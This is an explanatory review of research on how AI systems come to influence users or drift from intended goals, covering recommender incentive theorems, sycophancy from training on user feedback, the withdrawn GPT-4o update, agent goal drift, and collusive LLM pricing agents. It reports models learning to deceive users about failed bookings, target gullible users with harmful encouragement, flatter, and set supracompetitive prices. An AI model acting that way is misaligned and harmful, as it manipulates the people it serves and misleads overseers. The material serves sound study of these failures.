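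Influence can be optimal even if the user opposes it both before and after the change. In another example, a person in her natural state gives a reward of 5 for inaction and 0 for influence. Once influenced, she gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence, so she prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by keeping her in the state where she gives higher rewards for both options.

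### The long-horizon theorem

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The person starts in a natural cognitive state θ_N and can move to only one other, θ_I. She moves only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state of the world that the system can reach. Transitions are deterministic, and she never returns to θ_N after leaving it.

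Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state of the world and s′ its state just after the influence action. The theorem supposes that, for some positive number ε, there is a policy π such that

r̄(π, s′, θ_I) − max r̄(π_N, s₀, θ_N) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π_N that never influences the person. Then, if the horizon H is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences her. Put simply, if an influenced user brings in more per step than an uninfluenced user ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will do best by influencing her.

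In the proof, reaching the right state and taking the influence action takes a fixed number of steps and can lose only a fixed amount of reward. After that, the influencing policy averages more than ε extra reward per step compared with any policy that leaves the user alone. Over a long enough horizon, this gain exceeds the initial loss.

"Long enough" could mean longer than any real system plans for. If converting Ruth gained only one click every thousand days, making up the 28 clicks lost in converting her would take about 77 years. The theorem also assumes that the change is permanent. It doesn't cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, but the system still gains from influencing him because he enjoys what keeps him influenced. If a new taste faded quickly and renewing it lost more clicks than it gained, the system would never gain from influence, however long the horizon.

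### Why a short horizon is no cure

Making systems myopic, as the theorem might suggest, would not remove every incentive to influence users, because some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of *clickbait*, content that turns out worse than its title suggests. It gets more clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations.

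Suppose a trusting viewer gives a reward of 2 for an ordinary video and 3 for clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait she gives only 1 for any video. A myopic system serves clickbait at once, since 3 is more than 2. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, while serving only ordinary videos earns 20, so a system with a longer horizon delays or avoids the clickbait. If its score covers exactly ten steps, it does best by serving nine ordinary videos and then clickbait, for a total of 21, because the loss of trust comes after scoring ends. If it makes a new ten-step plan before each choice, clickbait is always the last step of the plan, so the system never serves it.

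Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons, according to Carroll and colleagues. But the change that removes clickbait may also let the system discover strategies that take longer to work, such as building a compulsive habit. They identify three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- It makes slower kinds of influence possible.
- It leaves more time for influence to repay its cost.
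- It brings delayed harms into the score, if they eventually reduce engagement.

These effects can combine so that influencing the user is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the user alone yields a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her yields −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 at each step after that.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if left alone | Total if influenced | Better option |
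|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave alone |

Shortening this system's horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create an incentive to change its users, even if the designer meant to make the system safer by removing that incentive.

A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation to maximise the watch time of the whole session. That watch time depends on what the user watches next, and therefore on later recommendations, although the system looks myopic because it makes one choice and predicts one number. Carroll and colleagues argue that a company that repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results should end up with the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. Repeated retraining, like population-based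 training, is a process outside the algorithm that can extend its effective horizon.

### Did the researchers build in the result?

Critics can object that these researchers designed their simulated worlds to reward manipulation. Krueger and colleagues concede that their simulated news site changes its users "by construction". But their comparison of two training methods still holds up, because both methods used the same site and the same score, and population-based training increased the shift without any change to the rules governing users.

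Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that, to test whether a recommender would learn to exploit polarisation, they needed a world in which it was possible. They based their rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but it is doubtful that the rule describes people in general. Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in attitudes when they reduced the share of like-minded posts in Facebook users' feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their simulation contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real system, and they call for richer models of users and longer sessions.

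In a follow-up master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage user manipulation. The thesis is about deliberate manipulation, so it doesn't support the claim that ordinary engagement rewards lead to manipulation by accident.

Carroll and colleagues defend their examples as existence proofs. One plausible counterexample is enough to disprove a designer's belief that real-time reward can never favour unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that people might plausibly give if asked to rate each outcome.

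A critic could accept Bob's numbers and conclude that the system *should* convert him, since he ends up with more reward. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare ratings from two different versions of Bob, and that philosophers dispute both assumptions. If natural Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could also rate it low enough to outweigh all the later approval. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings without end.

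These replies show that influence incentives are possible and that common training methods can produce systems that act on them, but they don't measure how large the incentives are on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

Most field experiments have found only small effects on users, but a large platform's recommender learns from many millions of people, so it could gain from changes in users that most experiments are too small to detect. But it would have to connect this month's clicks with recommendations from months ago, among thousands of other influences on each user, which is much harder than learning which video a user will open next.

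## How trained systems depart from their intended purpose in use

A system can serve its users badly even if it has no long-term strategy for changing them. Its developers may retrain it on answers that users approve of, and users sometimes approve of answers that harm them. A well-meant change to a service can produce new data from which the system learns to do the opposite of what was intended. An AI agent can also stop following its instructions partway through a long task, even without being retrained.

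### Retraining on approval

Developers of AI assistants usually pay people to compare answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is free and comes from the people who actually use the assistant. But a user may approve of an answer because it flatters her or because she can't see its mistakes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of what this can lead to. In each of four settings, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to give more answers like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, and repeated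 the process with the new version.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of an error the user couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after the user tried it | Leave out the dangers |
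| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though training optimised only one or two exchanges ahead, which is further evidence that a short optimisation horizon doesn't make a system safe. Horizons of up to ten exchanges made training unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

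At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged only them. The background information made this easier by implying that these users were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without that hint. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would find nothing wrong with about 49 in 50.

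Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. The first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to prevent harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which made a harmful model look safer.

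The second approach was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage harm.

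The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the study can't show how many real people would reward the same things. This limitation matters less because the targeting result required only a small minority of users.

Meta has tried a milder version on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the heart symbols users can attach to its replies. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers built a model to predict which replies would get one, and combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. Tripling that weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness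 scores by 16%.

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the larger weight said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the chatbot trained without hearts, and sometimes kept saying it to users who weren't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These faults are less serious than encouraging drug use, but they also come from rewarding a proxy for satisfaction.

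### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff had noticed a problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

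The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment removing the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

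OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on all of these. None of the company's tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

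### How much sycophancy comes from users?

The GPT-4o case suggests that users reward sycophancy, and a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude partly supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, or in which they handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the assistant.

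However, users gave well below average ratings to conversations that showed signs they had already acted on the assistant's words against their own values. Many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Ratings given before users see the consequences can't reflect that regret. The study doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

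Training on human preferences does not necessarily reproduce this pattern. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. The model chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts, and its choices did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

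How much feedback favours agreeable answers also depends on who gives it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three public collections of human judgements. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when a user made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answers they like. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Thumbs ratings probably resemble Chatbot Arena votes more closely.

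Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, a small model trained with scoring guides that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with guides that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy arises before models are trained on preferences. They applied three sycophancy tests to three open models at each stage of training. Once the models had learned from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One model, OLMo 3, showed a larger increase later, during reinforcement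 learning on tasks with checkable answers, when its rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

It is less clear how sycophantic models are before they learn from example answers. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy scores between 41% and 78% at that stage, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of sycophancy at the same stage didn't replicate on OpenAI's models.

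These results are evidence against attributing most of the sycophancy in released models to users. They are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because a model can start out sycophantic and become more so when its developers add users' ratings to the reward. Only the increase is system drift. The three open models learned from fixed collections of preferences, whereas Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained their model on ratings of its latest answers.

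### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A recommender can move away from its designers' aims even when its objective stays the same. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in which 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Once a clip appeared in a user's feed, the boost stopped for that user.

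The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Their total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, but their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

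These are averages over everyone in the group, most of whom never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that among people who saw one only because of the boost, night use rose by 93% of the average night use for all users. This overstates the percentage increase in their own night use, because the average includes the 34% of users who were never on the app at night during the campaign. The effect is still very large for one short video among the roughly 400 that the app shows a typical user each day.

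Luo and colleagues begin their explanation with a recommender that underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos. It rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence of its error. If changing the feed takes substantial effort, or happens only when the evidence passes some threshold, this small amount of evidence doesn't change it. They call the range in which evidence is too weak to prompt a change the *inaction zone*.

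Suppose Ruth's recommender has shown her 20 celebrity videos and she watched one, so it estimates a 5% chance that she will watch the next. It shows her more only if the estimate passes 8%, so it stops showing them. Then the campaign puts a reminder in her feed and she watches it. The estimate rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the recommender starts showing her more celebrity videos and continues after the campaign ends.

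On this account, the campaign revealed a preference that Ruth already had and corrected a stale user model. The alternative is that the reminder gave her a new taste, which would be induced preference change. Luo and colleagues have several reasons for favouring the first explanation:

- The effects outlasted the boost, whereas the novelty of a clip should wear off quickly.
- The recommender gave more space to categories that fans of celebrity videos had already tended to watch. The share of gaming videos rose by about 4%, for example, while the share of videos about books fell by about 2%.
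- Users watched a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been greatest in related categories, but it wasn't.
- Time spent on live streams, which lie outside the short-video recommender, didn't change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had made users fonder of the whole app.

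There is strong evidence that the recommender changed its behaviour, but weaker evidence that it discovered an existing preference, because nobody asked users what they liked before or after the campaign. If a reminder had created a new interest, users would also have clicked on related videos, and the recommender would have adjusted in much the same way. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out a general increase in users' willingness to watch.

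Two of the detailed results also fit the theory imperfectly. After the campaign, the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, much less than the share of gaming or anime videos did. The theory predicts the largest change among users who had previously been shown a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

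A change of habit could also explain some of the results. People who stayed up late during the campaign may have kept doing so afterwards, and they may prefer different videos at 3 a.m. than at noon. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, but this argument doesn't address a change in when people watch.

If the researchers are right, the recommender defeated the campaign's purpose by getting better at predicting what people would watch. A more accurate user model helps users only if the system uses it for something that is good for them. The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, so its results don't show how much harm the extra hours did.

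### Losing the goal during a long task

An AI agent's behaviour can change without new training, because everything it reads and does during a task becomes part of its *context*, the text it uses to choose its next step. Arike and colleagues tested this in a simulated investment firm. They told each agent either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profit. In each simulated quarter, the agent read prices, news and emails, then bought and sold shares. Some messages argued for the opposite goal, but none told the agent to adopt it.

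The main measure of drift compares the agent's purchases with those it made when left in peace:

drift = share of budget spent on suitable shares without pressure − share under pressure

If an agent spends 80% of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A second score measures inaction, such as failing to sell shares that no longer fit the agent's goal.

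The four agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now old models. After 30 steps under pressure, their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when their goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Telling them firmly to pursue only the assigned goal removed most of this drift.

Firm instructions were less effective when an agent had to change course. In another test, the agents sought profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. But when it came under pressure after 64 steps of seeking profit, it kept many of the shares it should have sold, with an inaction score of 0.72.

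The agents seem to drift because they continue the pattern of their own past actions, though Arike and colleagues regard their direct evidence for this as only suggestive. When the researchers erased the history but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer increased with the number of earlier steps. Context length doesn't seem to be the main cause, because most drift scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking steps with meaningless text of the same length.

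Newer agents also drift, at least under pressure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others went against them, such as one telling the agent to write passwords directly into the code. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. After each task, a program checked whether the agent's code broke the rule. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs of each version.

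The agents were generally more likely to break rules that went against security or privacy than rules that protected them. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that put speed before security, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule without pressure, but did so when comments appealed to privacy or, in one of the two security experiments, to security. In one experiment, however, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule that protected privacy when it stopped making users' data anonymous.

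Many people would be glad if an agent refused to put passwords in code, but anyone who can add a comment to the code could exploit this tendency, for example by inventing a security problem to stop the agent from carrying out a legitimate instruction. The study doesn't separate the effect of a long session from that of repeated arguments, because agents saw more hostile comments as the session went on. Two of the models also broke the password rule increasingly often without any pressure, but these violations may have been mistakes, because a second check found no sign that the agents had intended them.

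### Weights, data and context

The three routes change different parts of a system. Retraining changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, so it can affect every user at once.

| Route | What changes first | How fast | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on approval | The weights | A few rounds in simulation, or a single update for GPT-4o | Until developers restore or retrain the model |
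| Learning from an intervention | The data about users | Within the week of the campaign | At least eight weeks for night use |
| Drift during a long task | The context | Within nine tasks for GPT-5 mini under pressure | Usually until someone clears the context |

The speeds come from very different settings, so they are only a rough guide. Drift during a task is the fastest and the easiest to undo. Restoring GPT-4o was also simple once OpenAI decided to, because the company still had the earlier version. The effects of the sleep campaign would be harder for a platform to reverse, because they persisted after the boost ended, and by then the users' responses were mixed in with the rest of their viewing history.

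One kind of drift can also lead to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before her question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any retraining. If an assistant keeps such a profile in its memory, the profile continues to influence its answers in new conversations. If users then give the more agreeable answers a thumbs-up, and developers train on those ratings, an effect that came from the context can become part of the model's weights. Pricing agents can also influence one another through their data, because each learns from sales that depend partly on its competitors' prices.

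## Pricing agents and customers who learn from past prices

A pricing agent's data also depend on its own past prices, because customers remember them. Someone who paid £30 for a scarf last winter sees £20 as a bargain, while someone used to paying £17 finds it overpriced. An agent that ignores this memory can keep cutting its price until it earns less than if it had never changed it. When several agents compete, prices can instead drift upwards, at the customers' expense.

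### Reference prices

If p is the price and r the reference price (what customers regard as normal), Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, write demand as

base demand at p + η⁺(r − p), if p is below r
base demand at p − η⁻(p − r), if p is above r

Customers are *loss-averse* if η⁻ is larger than η⁺, so that a price £1 above the reference loses more sales than a price £1 below it gains.

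The usual rule for updating the reference is exponential smoothing, a weighted average of the old reference and the last price:

r_next = ζr + (1 − ζ)p

With ζ = 0.5, the reference moves halfway to each new price, and a price from five periods ago counts for only about 3% of it. Agrawal and Tang argue that shoppers now have longer memories, because Google compares a hotel's rate with its average over the past year and price-tracking sites show the history of many products. In their model every past price counts equally. If t is the number of the current period,

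r_next = (t × r + p)/(t + 1)

By the hundredth period, a new price moves the reference by only about 1% of the gap between them.

The best price path depends on which of the two rules customers follow. Under smoothing, if base demand is linear and customers are loss-averse, the best fixed price earns within a constant amount of the optimum, however many periods there are. Under averaging, the loss from any fixed price can grow in proportion to the number of periods, and the seller should start high and mark down. Agrawal and Tang prove that some markdown path is optimal if customers respond more to gains than to losses. If customers are loss-averse, the best markdown path falls short of the optimum, but the shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of periods.

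Suppose demand is 100 − 2p + 2(r − p), and r starts at £30. The table gives average revenue per period over 100 periods.

| Price path | Smoothing, halfway each time | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| £25 throughout | £1,255 | £1,263 |
| £30 for 50 periods, then £20 | £1,208 | £1,340 |

Customers forget the £30 price within a few periods of the cut under smoothing, whereas under averaging that price makes £20 look cheap for the rest of the run.

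### An agent that re-optimises every period

Suppose an agent faces this demand, with smoothing, and chooses the price that earns the most revenue in the current period. With the reference price r at £30, demand is 160 − 4p and revenue peaks at £20. But charging £20 lowers r to £25, which lowers demand in the next period, so the agent cuts its price again.

| Period | Reference price | Agent's price | Agent's revenue | Revenue from holding £25 |
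|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30.00 | £20.00 | £1,600 | £1,500 |
| 2 | £25.00 | £18.75 | £1,406 | £1,375 |
| 3 | £21.88 | £17.97 | £1,292 | £1,313 |
| Eventually | £16.67 | £16.67 | £1,111 | £1,250 |

The agent's own pricing produces these reference prices. Holding the price at £25 earns more per period from the third period on, and more in total from the fifth. A two-period test would therefore make the policy that earns less over time look better.

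In the agent's data, the fall in revenue looks like a loss of interest in the product. Customers bought 80 units at £20 in the first period, but they would buy only 53 at that price once their reference price had fallen to £16.67. The agent's discounts made customers less willing to pay £20, which is an induced preference change. The seller bears the loss, while customers benefit from lower prices.

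Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* that a model in which demand depends only on the current price can't capture this effect. They propose a method that tests whole sequences of prices. A coat seller, for example, would plan weekly prices for a whole autumn and winter, record the sales, update its estimates and plan the next season. The method's average loss per season shrinks towards zero as the number of seasons grows. Kazerouni and Van Roy note that such a seller is learning how to influence its customers. In the example above, a far-sighted agent has an influence incentive to keep the price at £25, because this keeps the reference price high.

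### Stable but not best

The agent stops at £16.67 because that price is the best response to the demand it has created. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general case. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

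Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average loss on the data it produces itself, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that *it* would produce.

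In the pricing example, θ is the price and the loss is minus the revenue. The stable price is £16.67. When customers' reference price is also £16.67, demand is 133.33 − 4p, and revenue is highest at a price of £16.67. The optimal price is £25, because revenue is p(100 − 2p) once the reference price has adjusted to match the price charged. An engineer who checked whether retraining still changed the price would find that it stayed at £16.67, and might conclude that the agent had finished learning.

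Retraining is certain to converge on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Retraining converges if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model, compared with how quickly the loss rises away from the best model for any given data. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

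To apply this, suppose the agent holds each price until the reference has caught up with it. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover the periods when the reference is still adjusting. We can summarise the demand data by the price that would maximise current revenue, 12.5 + r/4. Raising the agent's price by £1 eventually raises this revenue-maximising price by 25p, so ε = 0.25. In these units γ and β are both 8, so γ/β = 1 and the condition holds. Starting from £30, the agent's price goes to £20, £17.50 and then £16.88, and each step removes three quarters of the remaining distance to £16.67.

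If the condition fails, repeated retraining may never converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, but the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so with each retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Stable and optimal points can't be further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the agent can't charge more than £30, this limit is £15, and the actual gap is £8.33. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when people respond weakly to the model. If customers in the example cared three times as much about the reference price, so that demand was 100 − 2p + 6(r − p), retraining would still converge, but to a price of £10 that earns £800, while a price of £25 would still earn £1,250.

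### Customers who wait for the sale

The framework also covers people who adapt to a rule on purpose, such as loan applicants who change the details a bank's model uses. Shoppers do something similar when they notice that prices regularly fall and wait for a lower one. A customer with a reference price judges the current price by earlier ones, whereas a customer who waits compares it with the price she expects later. She may want the coat as much as ever at £30, but she now believes that it will soon cost £20.

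Suppose 100 people a week start looking for a coat. Seventy would pay £30, and the other 30 would pay only £20 and keep checking until the price falls. A seller that charges £30 for three weeks and £20 in the fourth takes £10,100 over the four weeks, compared with £8,400 from charging £30 throughout. But some of the 210 customers who would pay £30 in the first three weeks may learn to wait for the sale, and the seller loses £10 on each one who does. If half of them wait, the seller takes £9,050. If more than about 81% wait, it would take more by charging £30 throughout.

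With half of them waiting, the seller sells 35 coats in each ordinary week and 295 in the sale week. An agent that treats each week separately would conclude that a price of £20 brings in £5,900 a week and £30 only £1,050, and would make the discount permanent. The seller would then take only £2,000 a week, or £8,000 over four weeks, because some of the sale week's customers had delayed buying until the sale.

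*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) models a related response, in which a customer compares each offer with the best one she has recently had. A single deep discount therefore makes later offers less attractive until it drops out of her memory. The paper reduces the seller's problem to choosing a repeating cycle of prices. This approach works when customers consider only past offers, but customers who plan ahead can learn when the discounts come.

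### High prices among competing agents

In experiments, pricing agents often set *supracompetitive* prices, meaning prices above the competitive level, even though competition should push prices down. In most of these experiments, the competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit.

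*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05 for a market of four sellers whose costs are 1 per unit. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08, the same profit each seller earns at the competitive price. High prices should therefore collapse unless something deters sellers from undercutting.

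*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and kept written notes, but couldn't communicate. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and soon charged more than the competitive price. They charged most when the prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and less when it included a reminder that lower prices increase sales. The researchers also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so the notes seem to influence its behaviour as well as describe it.

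Lee ran a similar market with four sellers to see what happens when they use different models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 periods per run. In the table, extra profit is the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

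| Sellers | Share of extra profit captured | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT agents earned less than competitive profit because they charged too much. Each tried to keep its price near its rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last. They drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 runs and fell below cost in two. The Gemini agents always opened at 3.00. In four runs they stayed there, which hurt customers and earned the agents less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative outcome.

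Using different models didn't reliably lower prices. On average, mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets captured 40%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Lee reports that markets containing Gemini tended to capture more than their models did separately, while the market with one of each model captured less. But none of these effects stays significant on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons.

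### Patience, information and the number of sellers

In theory, a seller resists undercutting if it values future profit enough. Suppose that any price cut leads to competitive prices forever after. Keeping the high price is then worthwhile if the seller's discount factor, here written δ, is at least

(undercutting profit − high-price profit)/(undercutting profit − competitive profit)

With Lee's figures, the threshold is 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) also derive the threshold for a seller whose rival may not notice the price cut. In Lee's market, a 50% chance of going unnoticed would raise the threshold to about 0.70. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain if one seller is impatient or can't see what the others charge.

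Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to use δ = 0.95 and myopic agents to use δ = 0. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. Unless otherwise noted in the table, agents were patient and could see each other's past prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers |
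|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent | 1.51 to 1.58 | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

A larger model paired with a smaller one took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two models of equal size, but the final price was almost the same. The larger model set a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow.

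The last two rows understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter. With four sellers it is 1.33, so the average price was about 23% above it. With five sellers it is about 1.31, so the average price was 15% above it.

With GPT-5 mini, differences between agents also lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 36% when a patient agent was paired with a myopic one, and to 42% when one agent could not see its rival's prices.

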